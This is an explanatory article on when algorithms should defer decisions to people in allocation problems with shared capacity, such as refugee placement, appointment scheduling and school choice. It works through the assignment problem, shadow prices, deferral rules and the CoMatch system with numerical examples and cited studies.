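# Deferring to Human Judgment When Decisions Share Limited Resources

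## What are coupled decisions, and what does it mean to defer to a person?

Many agencies, hospitals and schools now use an algorithm and a person together to allocate scarce resources. The algorithm proposes who gets what, and the person decides some of the cases or can change the proposal. Refugee resettlement is one example. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the American system, in which the government clears refugees for entry and private resettlement agencies choose where most of them will live. Each agency works through local offices, called affiliates, which can take only a limited number of refugees a year. The agencies meet every week or two to divide up the newly cleared families, and each agency has to place its share before it knows who will come later in the year.

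HIAS, one of the resettlement agencies, gives the example of an Arabic-speaking family of five from Syria in *New Software Does the Hard Work in Placing Refugees*. Several HIAS affiliates could serve such a family. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of them still have room, one in a town with space for one more family and one in a city with plenty. A model trained on the employment records of earlier arrivals estimates that the chance of someone in the family soon finding work is 60 percent in the town and 55 percent in the city. Considered alone, the family should go to the town. But a second family in the same weekly batch has a 50 percent chance in the town and a 20 percent chance in the city. Giving the town's last opening to the second family instead lowers the Syrian family's chance by five percentage points and raises the second family's by 30. The expected number of families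 with someone in work rises from 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 to 0.55 + 0.50 = 1.05.

A matching assigns people to places, organs or other resources without exceeding any resource's capacity, which is the number of people it can take. Decisions are coupled when the choice for one case changes the options or outcomes of others, as it does for the two families here. A family that misses the town because the other got it suffers displacement. Diagnoses from chest X-rays are not coupled, because finding pneumonia in one patient doesn't change the next patient's diagnosis.

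Decisions are less tightly coupled when there is spare capacity. Ahani and colleagues tested a simple procedure on HIAS's arrivals from 2014 to 2019, giving each refugee the best affiliate with room left. Total predicted employment was 99 percent of what perfect hindsight would have achieved in 2018, and roughly 90 percent in each of the other years. Arrivals in 2018 filled 48 percent of capacity, compared with 84 to 97 percent in the other years, so most people could have their best place without displacing someone else.

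### The assignment problem

The choice between the two families is a tiny instance of a standard problem in operations research. Write $u_{ir}$ for the predicted benefit of giving person $i$ a place at resource $r$, and $c_r$ for the capacity of that resource. Let $x_{ir}$ equal 1 if person $i$ gets resource $r$ and 0 if not. The assignment problem is then a linear program:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{i}\sum_{r} u_{ir}\,x_{ir}\\
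\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{r} x_{ir}\le 1 \quad\text{for every person } i,\\
& \sum_{i} x_{ir}\le c_r \quad\text{for every resource } r,\\
& x_{ir}\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line adds up the predicted benefits of everyone's placement. The constraint for each person allows at most one place, and the constraint for each resource keeps it within capacity. Only the capacity constraints link one person's placement to another's. Without them, the problem splits into separate decisions, and each person gets the place with the highest $u_{ir}$.

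As written, the program would permit half a person in one town and half in another. This is harmless when each case uses one unit of capacity, because some optimal solution then always consists of whole numbers. But an affiliate's capacity counts refugees, so a family of five uses five units, and the solver may split the family. Ahani and colleagues therefore require every $x_{ir}$ to be 0 or 1 when they place whole families. Their employment results were nearly the same as those for single refugees.

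The solution can be no better than the numbers $u_{ir}$. Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, point out that the program maximises predicted employment, which is sure to maximise expected employment only if the predicted probabilities are the true ones. They doubt that this holds in practice. Each placement policy produces its own mix of refugees in each town, and a model trained on data from an old policy may make wrong predictions under a new one.

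The same program also yields the shadow price of a resource, which is the total benefit lost elsewhere when somebody uses one unit of its capacity. The town's last opening has a shadow price of 0.30 to the Syrian family, because the other family's chance of work falls from 50 to 20 percent if the Syrian family takes it. An officer who still wanted the town for the Syrian family would have to believe it was worth more than 30 percentage points to them, while the model's estimate is five. Solvers can compute these prices for all the affiliates at once.

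### Four places for human judgment

Agencies leave decisions to people because a person may have information that the model lacks. For example, Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement* recounts that when staff at the agency Global Refuge placed refugees by hand, they looked at which affiliates had counselling for trauma survivors.

Such knowledge can enter before the matching, when people supply information or set priorities. Some affiliates have no translators for a given language, or cannot support single parents. Ahani and colleagues assign a benefit of minus infinity to any pairing of a case with an affiliate that cannot serve it, so the solver never chooses that pairing. People also set priorities at this stage. In Switzerland, the State Secretariat for Migration tested GeoMatch, a tool that recommends a canton for each refugee case. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues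 (2026) report in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* that the tool was designed to maximize total employment under strict quotas for each canton and national origin. It used a short list of predictors that the Secretariat had picked from its own register, which had no data on education, occupation, earlier work or knowledge of the local language. An advantage of using human judgment at this stage is that the solver can still rearrange everyone else's placement around it.

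A system can also place some people and leave the other decisions to a person, which is called deferral. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) presents CoMatch, a system built for problems such as giving patients appointments. Its algorithm makes a chosen number of matches, selecting the set with the highest total confidence. A person then assigns the remaining patients to the residual capacity, meaning the places left after the system's assignments. Cases can also be left to a person without anyone planning it. Late in the year, a refugee family may be compatible only with affiliates that are already full. At HIAS, the arrivals officer then settles the case by hand, by getting a capacity raised or overruling an incompatibility.

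An override comes later, when a person replaces a decision or recommendation that the system has already made. For example, GeoMatch recommended a canton, and the Swiss placement officers could choose a different one. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, study caseworkers in homelessness services, who can depart from a default rule and give a household scarce transitional housing instead of a bed in an emergency shelter. Overrides and deferrals both end with a person's choice, but someone deciding a deferred case picks among places that are still free, while someone overriding a finished matching may take a place that the system had meant for somebody else. In homelessness services, that place may have been meant for a household that has not arrived yet.

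People can also audit decisions afterwards, as they do in American organ allocation. For each donated organ, a computer produces a match run, a ranked list of patients, and the organisations that procure organs are supposed to make offers in that order. When they skip a patient, they record a code for the reason. *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, from HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees the transplant network, lists the codes that mark a departure from the sequence and announces audits of the vaguest one, "Other, specify". A committee of the network also looks for patterns of noncompliance, according to HRSA's *Staying Compliant*. Departures are intended to place organs faster in exceptional cases, as *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains. But HRSA says that more organs have gone unused as departures have become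 more common, and that organisations with more departures tend to have more unused organs. These correlations don't show that departures cause organs to go unused, because a series of hard-to-place organs could increase both. Audits can change how people make later decisions, but they cannot return an organ to the patient who was next on the list.

### The rule for a single case

Most research on when a machine should hand a decision to a person developed around tasks where decisions don't share limited resources, such as reading scans or moderating posts. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, trace this research to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer when they are too uncertain. In 2018 Madras and colleagues objected that a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the person, who might do more good on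 another case. They proposed learning to defer, which means training a rule to decide whether the model or a human expert handles each case.

Let $x$ stand for the recorded facts of a case. Write $e_M(x)$ for the model's expected error on such a case, $e_H(x)$ for the person's expected error, and $c$ for the cost of asking the person, in the same units as the errors. The rule is to defer when

$$e_H(x) + c < e_M(x).$$

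Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of X-ray 20 percent of the time, a radiologist misreads it 8 percent of the time, and the hospital counts a radiologist's attention as equal to 5 points of error. The X-ray goes to the radiologist, whose total of 13 is below the model's 20. If the model errs only 10 percent of the time on another kind of X-ray and the radiologist still errs 8 percent, the model keeps the case, even though the radiologist would be slightly more accurate. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in this form, except that ties go to the expert. For a fixed model, the rule minimises the average error plus $c$ (here 5 points) times the share of cases deferred.

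In practice, $e_M$ and $e_H$ are unknown, so the system has to learn them or learn the comparison directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, learn the comparison by treating "defer" as one more possible answer next to the ordinary labels and training a single network on past cases that include the expert's decisions. They also note that the expert may have side-information, while the rule's only input is $x$. The rule can learn that radiologists do well on a certain type of scan, but not that today's radiologist has noticed something in this patient's chart.

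The inequality contains nothing about any other case, which is why it can go wrong once cases share capacity.

All these arrangements aim for complementarity, where a person and an algorithm together do better than either does alone. On average, human-AI teams do not achieve this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The combinations beat people working alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself, the combinations did worse than whichever was better, person or AI, by about a third of a standard deviation. Combinations that divided the labour between person and AI did better than the rest, but this comparison was exploratory and covered very different experiments, so other differences between them could explain the result. Probably few of these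 tasks resembled matching, so the figures are best taken as a reason not to assume complementarity.

Complementarity is possible even when the person predicts worse than the algorithm. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a case where the expert sees a fact hidden from the algorithm but still predicts worse overall, because the expert handles the rest of the evidence badly. The expert's predictions nevertheless contain information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. The useful question is therefore whether human judgment can improve the best feasible algorithm, as *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) frames it. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) mentions a related demand from earlier work that anyone who expects complementarity should name its source, such as different information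 or different objectives.

In a matching, "better" has to mean a higher total over everyone. Suppose the officer learns that a member of the Syrian family needs counselling that only the town offers, so the family's true chances of work are 70 percent in the town and 30 percent in the city. Moving the family to the town raises its chances by 40 percentage points and lowers the other family's by 30, so the override improves the total by 10 points. If the family's true chance in the town were 55 percent, the officer would still be right that the family would do better there, but the move would lower the total by 5 points.

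### Places and reviewers' time

These systems can run out of the resource being allocated, like the opening in the town, or of time from the people who review cases. The two shortages call for different remedies.

Reviewers' time can couple otherwise unrelated decisions. Leitão and colleagues give the example of online fraud detection, where thousands of purchases come in every day and human analysts can review perhaps 5 percent of them. An analyst who is busy with one purchase is unavailable for the next, even though blocking a purchase uses up nothing that another customer needs. If one analyst is better than the others at everything, the single-case rule sends that analyst every case. A team with fixed hours would do better to save that analyst for the cases that colleagues are most likely to get wrong.

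In placement work, both shortages occur together. Before Global Refuge had software, its staff met weekly, consulted several spreadsheets and spent many hours matching refugees to locations that were filling up. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues encountered the same combination in an experiment where volunteers assigned up to 20 patients to appointment slots at a fictional hospital. In a pilot with a 90-second limit, many volunteers ran out of time before placing everyone, so the researchers extended the limit to two minutes.

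## Why does deferring case by case fail when cases share capacity?

The rule for a single case assumes separability. The total loss is a sum with one term per case, and each term depends only on the decision about that case. Mozannar and Sontag write a system's loss in this way, as an average over cases. A case contributes the classifier's cost if the model decides it and the expert's cost if the system defers it. For $n$ cases, let $d_i$ equal 1 if the system defers case $i$ and 0 if the model keeps it. With the same symbols as before, the total is

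$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-d_i)\,e_M(x_i)+d_i\,\big(e_H(x_i)+c\big)\Big].$$

Switching $d_3$ from 0 to 1 changes only the third term, so the sum is smallest when each term is as small as possible. The single-case rule minimises each term.

Later research has mostly kept this premise. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) lets a system choose among several experts, but the loss for a deferred case is still the chosen expert's error plus a fixed penalty, whatever happens to the other cases. Most work still pairs one model with one human, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). Some recent papers drop the fixed penalty. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), for example, the penalty for deferring depends on the current state, because experts can handle only a limited number of cases.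 That limit is on reviewers' time. A shortage of places also prevents losses from being added up case by case, but for a different reason.

When places are limited, the person's expected error $e_H(x_i)$ is no longer a property of case $i$. How well an officer can do for a family depends on which towns still have room, which depends on where the system has put everyone else. Let $D$ be the set of deferred cases, $m(i)$ the place that the system gives to case $i$, and $v_{ir}$ the true benefit of placing $i$ at $r$, as opposed to the predicted benefit $u_{ir}$. The total benefit is

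$$V(D)=\sum_{i\notin D} v_{i,m(i)}+H(D,\bar c),$$

where $H$ is the benefit that the person achieves for the deferred cases with the residual capacity $\bar c$. Since $\bar c$ depends on the system's placements, the value of deferring one case can change with the decision about another.

### Two patients and two slots

Suppose a clinic has two appointment slots that hold one patient each. The numbers below are the chances that a patient benefits from an appointment.

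| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, true and predicted | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Patient B, true | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Patient B, predicted | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model is right about A. The receptionist knows that B relies on a daughter for transport and that the daughter is free only at the time of slot 1, but the model doesn't have this information.

The model estimates that giving A slot 1 and B slot 2 is worth 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and that the reverse is worth 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so the system places A in slot 1. It is unsure about B, so it defers B to the receptionist, who has only slot 2 left. The true total is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, the same as if the system had not deferred. If it had consulted the receptionist before placing A, the receptionist could have put A in slot 2 and B in slot 1, for a total of 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7.

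Calculating the value of deferral for B alone gives the wrong answer whether or not A already has slot 1. With both slots open, the model is indifferent between them and would average 0.5 by picking one at random, while the receptionist would pick slot 1 and achieve 0.9, so deferring B appears to be worth 0.4. Deferring B is actually worth nothing once A has slot 1, and consulting the receptionist before then is worth 0.7.

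The harmful decision was putting A in slot 1, even though the model was exactly right about A. The single-case rule would never defer A, because the receptionist can't predict A's chances any better. But the model's mistake about B also made the shadow price of slot 1 wrong. According to the model, B loses nothing when A takes the slot. B actually loses 0.8, far more than the 0.1 that A gains.

### Early commitments

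A reviewer's knowledge is useful only while there is still a choice to make. If one place remains, or the remaining places all suit the deferred case equally well, even the best-informed reviewer can do no better than the model. Systems that make their most confident placements first are prone to this problem because those placements may well use up the places that suit most people. CoMatch chooses its placements jointly, unlike the earlier triage systems that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues contrast it with, but it too leaves the reviewer only the places that remain.

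In refugee placement, commitments also build up over time. An officer may know in August that a family needs a particular town, but if families the agency placed in March have already filled it, deferring to the officer won't free a place there.

A related problem arises in research on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes work in which irreversible early errors make timely deferral more valuable. Waiting may provide evidence about whether the agent needs help, but the agent may take an irreversible step in the meantime. At the clinic, the irreversible step is confirming A's appointment. Holding slot 1 open until the receptionist answers would avoid it, but A would have to wait.

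### Overrides and displacement

An override can undo a commitment, but only by taking a place from someone else. After the system has finished, the receptionist could move B into slot 1 and A into slot 2. B gains 0.8, A loses 0.1, and the total rises to 1.7. If A's chance in slot 2 were 0.05 instead of 0.8, A would lose 0.85, which is more than B gains. B's file is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether the override would raise the total. With more patients, A might displace a third person, who displaces a fourth, and the effect of the override is the sum of all their gains and losses.

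Several people can also make choices that are each correct but can't all be carried out. For example, two officers may find that different families need to go to the same town, which may have only one opening.

In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) measured how much this can matter for algorithmic recourse, which tells rejected applicants the easiest change that would get them accepted. For example, a bank might advise someone to pay off a certain amount of debt. Standard methods compute this advice for each applicant alone, as if the bank could lend to everyone who followed it.

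Their larger experiments had 200 applicants and 15 providers, each with its own classifier for accepting or rejecting people. The applicants came from two datasets, one about credit-card defaults and one, COMPAS, about criminal defendants. All 15 providers initially rejected every applicant. For each of the 3,000 applicant-provider pairs, the researchers computed the minimum cost $c_{ij}$ of a change that would get applicant $i$ accepted by provider $j$, and converted it into a benefit $e^{-\gamma c_{ij}}$, so lower-cost changes count for more. The providers had 200 places in total, enough for everyone, but some had many and others few.

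The researchers then compared the total from the best matching within the providers' capacities with an ideal total, in which every applicant gets the provider with the easiest change, regardless of capacity. The best matching reached 84.1 percent of the ideal on the credit data and 83.2 percent on COMPAS.

These figures describe the best case for uncoordinated advice. If applicants followed their individual advice and full providers turned some of them away, the result would still be a matching within capacity, so it could not beat the best such matching. At least 16 or 17 percent of the promised benefit is therefore out of reach in these experiments. The size of the loss depends on $\gamma$, which the researchers set to 100. On the credit data, the ratio is 1 when $\gamma$ is 0, falls to a minimum near 1,000 and then rises again. The experiments are better evidence that individually correct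 advice can fail collectively than of how much benefit it would typically lose.

School choice in New York is a more realistic case. Eighth-graders rank high school programmes, and a central algorithm gives each student at most one place. The city tells applicants how likely they are to get an offer from each programme, with "High" meaning at least 99 percent. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses 2024–25 applications to simulate a recommendation system for students from middle schools that send few pupils to high-performing programmes. In the naive version, each student gets a recommendation for every nearby high-performing programme where their chance is High, subject to a few further eligibility conditions.

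When 20 percent of these students put a recommended programme at the top of their list, acceptance among applicants with a High chance fell below 80 percent at 7 of the 56 programmes. When 50 percent did so, this happened at 15 programmes. Each prediction was made as if the other students hadn't received the same advice. Students with only one suitable programme nearby fared worst. At 20 percent adoption, 51.6 percent of those who applied to it on the system's advice got in, compared with 91.3 percent of students with five or more options.

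In the simulation, capping the number of recommendations for each programme and spreading them across students raised the overall acceptance rate at recommended programmes from 70 to 89 percent. The number of students who got into a recommended programme rose from 1,597 to 1,744, even though the system sent 39 percent fewer recommendations. Chiang and colleagues then sent capped recommendations to 444 applicants in a trial during the 2025–26 admissions cycle, and no recommended programme rejected any of them. However, the trial had no group with uncapped recommendations, and 444 applicants might not have overcrowded the 15 programmes anyway, so the evidence that the caps prevent rejections comes from the simulation.

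### Uncertainty and the value of asking

A person's answer is valuable only if it could change what the system does, so when a system has time to ask about only a few cases, the ones where its model is least certain are not always the best to ask about. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measure this value with what they call boundary regret. After the person answers, the system updates its probabilities. Boundary regret is the expected reward of the best action under the new probabilities minus that of the action the model would have chosen alone, under the same probabilities. It is zero if the model's original action is still best. They prove that the value of consulting the person equals the average boundary regret over all the answers the person might give.

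They applied the measure to five radiologists and an image classifier that read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, and looked at the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most. When a missed condition and a false alarm were equally bad, only 11.2 percent of these cases had an estimated decision value of zero. With the same radiologists and model, the share rose to 97.4 percent when a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss. The best action was then to treat a patient only if the probability of disease exceeded five in six, and the radiologists' readings seldom moved a case across that threshold.

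Shah and colleagues study separate decisions, but the reasoning carries over to a matching if the "action" is the whole matching. Let $M$ range over the matchings that respect capacity, let $U(M)$ be the total benefit, and let $h$ be the person's answer. The value of asking is

$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\max_M \mathbb{E}[U(M)\mid h]\Big]-\max_M \mathbb{E}[U(M)].$$

In the clinic, suppose the model's two predictions of 0.5 for B are right on average. Half the patients like B have a chance of 0.9 in slot 1 and 0.1 in slot 2, and the other half have the reverse. Without asking the receptionist, the best matching has an expected total of 1.4. If the receptionist reports that B needs slot 1, the best total is 1.7. If B needs slot 2, it is 1.8, because A can keep slot 1. The average is 1.75, so asking before anyone has a slot raises the expected total by 0.35. Asking after A has slot 1 adds nothing, because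 B can only get slot 2.

Patient C can come only to a third slot that nobody else can use. C's chance of benefit there is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the model can't determine which. Its prediction is as uncertain for C as for B, but C gets the third slot whatever the receptionist says. A system that ranked cases by uncertainty would be as likely to use its question on C as on B.

The uncertainty of a prediction still limits how much asking a human about it can help. If the answer corrects one predicted benefit by 0.1, rearranging the matching can gain at most 0.1. So a system can safely skip predictions that are almost certainly right, but it has to consider the rest of the matching to choose which uncertain ones to ask about.

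*Active Learning for Matching Problems* (Charlin, Zemel and Boutilier, 2012) compared ways of choosing which ratings to ask people for. It used three datasets, matching 300 people to jokes, 48 senior reviewers to 1,251 conference submissions, and 250 users of a dating site to other users. The system started with a few ratings from each person, predicted the rest, and asked for more in rounds. Asking for the most uncertain ratings only occasionally beat asking for random ones. On all three datasets, methods that took the matching into account consistently did better than asking for the most uncertain ratings.

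One of these methods draws 50 plausible versions of the full table of ratings and solves the matching for each. It then selects questions about the pairs whose inclusion is most in doubt, such as a reviewer and a paper matched in about half of the solutions. If a reviewer's suitability for a paper is very uncertain but almost certainly below a competitor's, the pair rarely appears in the solutions, so the method doesn't select it. The people in this study answered questions about their own tastes or expertise, so the experiment doesn't show how well a caseworker would answer questions about someone else.

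### Accurate predictions and good allocations

Charlin and colleagues also found no correlation between how well a method predicted ratings and how good its matchings were. The clinic example helps explain how this can happen. The first model's errors for A and B across the two slots were 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, an average of 0.2. Suppose a second model predicts 0.4 and 0.3 for A, and 0.5 and 0.1 for B. Its average error is 0.35, so it is the worse predictor. But its predictions for A in slot 2 and B in slot 1 total 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, while the reverse totals 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Choosing the higher total gives the matching that is truly worth 1.7. The second model underestimates A by 0.5 in both slots, but this doesn't change the matching because A gets one of the slots either way. The matching depends on how much each patient would lose by moving to the other slot, and the second model gets those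 differences roughly right.

Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulates 500 emergency patients who share 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. The simulation holds predictive accuracy fixed and varies the rule that turns predictions into allocations. The model's AUROC is 0.85, so it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it 85 percent of the time. A risk-threshold rule gives resources to patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level, until the resources run out. The allocation-aware rule estimates how much a resource would reduce each patient's risk, weights that reduction by the severity of the condition, and serves the patients with the largest weighted reductions first.

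Over 100 runs, the allocation-aware rule achieved 18 to 25 percent more total benefit than the risk threshold, and 45 to 60 percent more than random allocation. Its lead over the threshold grew as capacity shrank relative to demand.

The comparison favours the winning allocation-aware rule, because Ferzana scores the rules on much the same quantity that it maximises. The patients are synthetic, and no human reviewer takes part. The formulation also sets no limit on how many resources one patient can receive, so the best allocation simply ranks patients by benefit for each resource. Much of the gain probably comes from using benefit instead of risk, since a patient may be very likely to deteriorate with or without a monitored bed. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about displacement between people with different needs, but it does show that two hospitals with equally accurate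 predictions could get quite different value from the same beds.

Scoring decisions one at a time can also lead an evaluator to blame the wrong decision-maker. At the clinic, the model's patient had a 0.9 chance of benefit and the receptionist's had 0.1, so an evaluator might conclude that the receptionist should handle fewer cases. But the receptionist made the only choice available, and the model's placement of A caused the bad result.

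### When capacity is plentiful

These failures disappear when every resource has room for everyone who would be best off there. Everyone's best individual placement then fits within capacity, and no other matching can have a higher total. If slot 1 had room for two, the system could place A there and defer B alone, and the receptionist could still put B there too, for the highest possible total of 1.8.

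Having enough places overall does not ensure that they are where they are needed. In the recourse experiments, 200 places for 200 applicants still left a gap of about a sixth. Khotanlou and colleagues closed it completely by moving the same 200 places to the providers where applicants' changes were easiest. They point out that the gap is certain to be zero only if every provider could take all the applicants. Otherwise, it depends on where the places are. Even in a year like 2018, when HIAS's arrivals filled less than half of its capacity, an officer might want to place a case in the one town that was full.

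How strongly cases affect one another also depends on how many people act on the same information. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) gave unemployed people information about vacancies and suggested occupations to them, varying by region the share of job seekers who received this advice. Where fewer than half received it, the advice raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5 to 9.5 percent. At higher shares, Altmann and colleagues found that recipients harmed one another's prospects by competing for similar vacancies. Such interference, where treating one person affects another's outcome, can make a small trial look better than a full rollout. Similarly, a few deferrals or overrides may be harmless in a system where hundreds would compete for the same capacity.

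Human judgment can still be useful when capacity is plentiful. Ferzana argues that better information is worth little when resources are abundant, because most patients can then receive care regardless of priority. That holds for identical hospital beds, but different towns and appointment times suit different people, so someone still has to know that B needs slot 1.

An agency could check whether its cases are coupled by looking at the shadow prices from its matching software, but those prices come from the model's predictions. At the clinic, they would have shown that A's use of slot 1 left B no worse off. It is safer to check whether there would still be enough places if the reviewers' corrections all pointed to the same town or slot.

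## How can a system choose which placements to leave to a person?

Because every placement changes what is left for the others, a system has to choose which cases to defer for the whole pool at once. CoMatch, which Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues published in August 2025, does this with a single linear program. Given a pool of $n$ people, it places $n-b$ of them and leaves the other $b$ placements to a person. Over many pools, it learns which value of $b$ works best.

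### The program

CoMatch solves the assignment problem, maximising total predicted benefit with at most one place per person and no resource over capacity. It adds one constraint, which fixes the number of placements:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{r} x_{ir}= n-b.$$ With $b=0$ the system places everyone, and with $b=n$ it places nobody. For values in between, the solver picks the people and their places together. Suppose three patients share three slots with one place each, and the model predicts these chances of benefit:

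| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient E | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Patient F | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Patient G | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With $b=1$, the system makes two placements. The program puts E in slot 2 and F in slot 1, for a total of 0.85 + 0.8 = 1.65, and leaves G and slot 3 to the receptionist. If the system took the highest number first, it would put E in slot 1, and the best remaining placement would be G's, for a total of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2.

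The ordinary assignment problem has an optimal solution in whole numbers when each case uses one unit of capacity, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues prove that the extra constraint doesn't change this. The constraints form the rows of a table with one column for each pairing of a person with a resource. Each column has a 1 in one person's row, one resource's row and the row for the total. By a standard theorem, whole-number limits give a whole-number optimal solution if every selection of rows can be split into two groups whose sums differ by at most 1 in every column. If a selection leaves out the total row, the people's rows form one group and the resources' rows form the other. If it includes the total row, that row forms one group and the remaining rows form the other. The remaining rows add up to 0, 1 or 2 in each column, which differs from the total row's 1 by at most 1.

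### Learning how many to defer

Write $V(b)$ for the average number of people who benefit when the system defers $b$ of them. The algorithm works alone at $b=0$ and the person works alone at $b=n$. If $b^*$ is the value with the highest average, then

$$V(b^*)=\max_b V(b)\ \ge\ \max\{V(0),\,V(n)\}.$$

This is the whole argument for CoMatch's guarantee of doing at least as well as either party alone. The guarantee would hold for any way of picking the $b$ people, even at random, provided that both extremes are among the options, so it isn't evidence that the program picks them well. It also allows a tie, as when $b^*=n$ and the person does best without the system. Because the guarantee concerns averages over many pools, the combination can still do worse than either party on a particular pool.

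Nobody knows $V(b)$ in advance, so the system has to try different values. Trying them costs something, because pools that get a poor value have worse outcomes. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. CoMatch uses a well-known algorithm for such problems, UCB1. For each new pool, it chooses the $b$ with the highest value of

$$\hat V(b)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{m_b}},$$

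where $\hat V(b)$ is the average result with $b$ so far, $m_b$ is the number of pools that have had this $b$, and $T$ is the total number of pools planned. The second term is a bonus for options with little data. Suppose that $T$ is 2,000, that deferring 10 people has benefited 60 percent of patients over 100 pools, and that deferring 18 has benefited 58 percent over 25 pools. The scores are 0.60 + 0.39 = 0.99 and 0.58 + 0.78 = 1.36, so the next pool gets $b=18$. As the data accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the system settles on the values with the best averages.

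Regret is the total benefit under the best fixed $b$ minus the total the system achieved while learning. For UCB1, the expected regret after $t$ pools is at most of order $\sqrt{N t\log T}$, where $N$ is the largest pool size. The average expected loss per pool is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{N\log T/t}$. It shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since halving this bound takes four times as many pools.

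With 20 patients per pool, the limit after 2,000 pools is still about 0.28, ignoring a constant factor and measuring benefit as the share of patients who benefit. UCB1 usually does better than this worst case. But an agency that places refugees once a week would need 38 years to get through 2,000 pools, and it would learn who had found work only months after each placement.

### The hospital experiment

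To test CoMatch, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues recruited people online to book patients into their fictional hospital. They excluded 56 people who failed attention checks, and the remaining 800 participants completed 6,400 tasks. Each task had 20 patients and ten half-day slots from Monday morning to Friday afternoon. Every slot had two places, just enough for all the patients. The system placed $20-b$ patients, and the participant had two minutes to place the rest. Each participant did eight tasks, in which $b$ took either the even values from 6 to 20 or the odd values from 5 to 19. The researchers left out smaller values because people found those tasks trivial.

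Participants saw a grid of patients and slots, with darker green for a higher true chance that the patient would attend. The algorithm had only each patient's type, one of three, and used the average chance for that type in each slot. The researchers built in this difference to represent a professional who knows more than the database contains.

The true chances also depended on a hidden number between 0 and 1 for each patient, which measures reliability. For example, two patients of the most common type might have hidden numbers of 0.8 and 0.2. On Monday morning, their chances of coming are about 0.57 and 0.43. On Tuesday afternoon, when patients of this type are mostly either very likely or very unlikely to come, their chances are about 0.93 and nearly zero. The right choice is to give Tuesday to the reliable patient and Monday to the other, for a total of 1.36, compared with 0.57 for the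 reverse. The participant can see this from the colours, but the algorithm has no information that distinguishes the two patients.

The researchers then ran UCB1 on the stored solutions, in simulated runs of 2,000 tasks. They scored each matching by the true chances, which is less noisy than counting who turns up, the only option for a real hospital. Average benefit rose with $b$ up to $b=18$, then declined. At its peak, it was higher than for participants alone, who did better than the algorithm alone. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues plot these averages without giving the numbers, so the size of the gain is unclear.

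At $b=18$, the algorithm places only two patients, and the participant places the other 18, or 90 percent. The highest average in the study's tables is 0.71, for one type of patient on Tuesday afternoon, so the algorithm almost always places two patients of that type in that slot.

The best value also depended on who was deciding. The researchers ranked participants by the quality of their matchings and ran UCB1 separately for each group:

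| Participants | Best $b$ |
|---|---|
| Top 40 percent | 20 |
| Middle 20 percent | 15 |
| Bottom 40 percent | 18 |

The top group did best with no help. The middle group and the algorithm did better together than either did alone. The bottom group's 18 is less informative than it looks, because this group did poorly at every $b$ above 10, and no value was reliably better than the others.

That 18 also depends on how the researchers handled unfinished tasks. Participants left more patients without a slot as $b$ grew, and the main analysis assigned those patients to the remaining slots at random. When the researchers instead counted them as receiving no appointment, the bottom group's best value fell to 10, while the other groups' values stayed the same. The algorithm alone then did much better than the bottom group alone, though it had done slightly worse under random assignment. Having the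 algorithm place the patients that participants ran out of time for would probably have reduced the penalty for giving people too many cases, but the researchers didn't try this.

Participants who finished every task came close to the best possible result even with all 20 patients, which suggests that the combination's advantage came mainly from saving time. The algorithm had no information that the participants lacked, so it could only help by reducing their workload. The study shows that CoMatch can find a good division of labour for people working against the clock. It doesn't test the case where the person and the model each have information the other lacks.

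### Who gets left over

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues describe CoMatch as making the decisions it is most confident in, but its confidence score measures the predicted chance of benefit, not the certainty of that prediction. A 10 percent predicted chance that a patient will attend counts as low confidence, even if that estimate is reliable. CoMatch therefore places people with high predicted benefit itself and tends to leave those with poor prospects to the reviewer, who can offer them only the places that remain.

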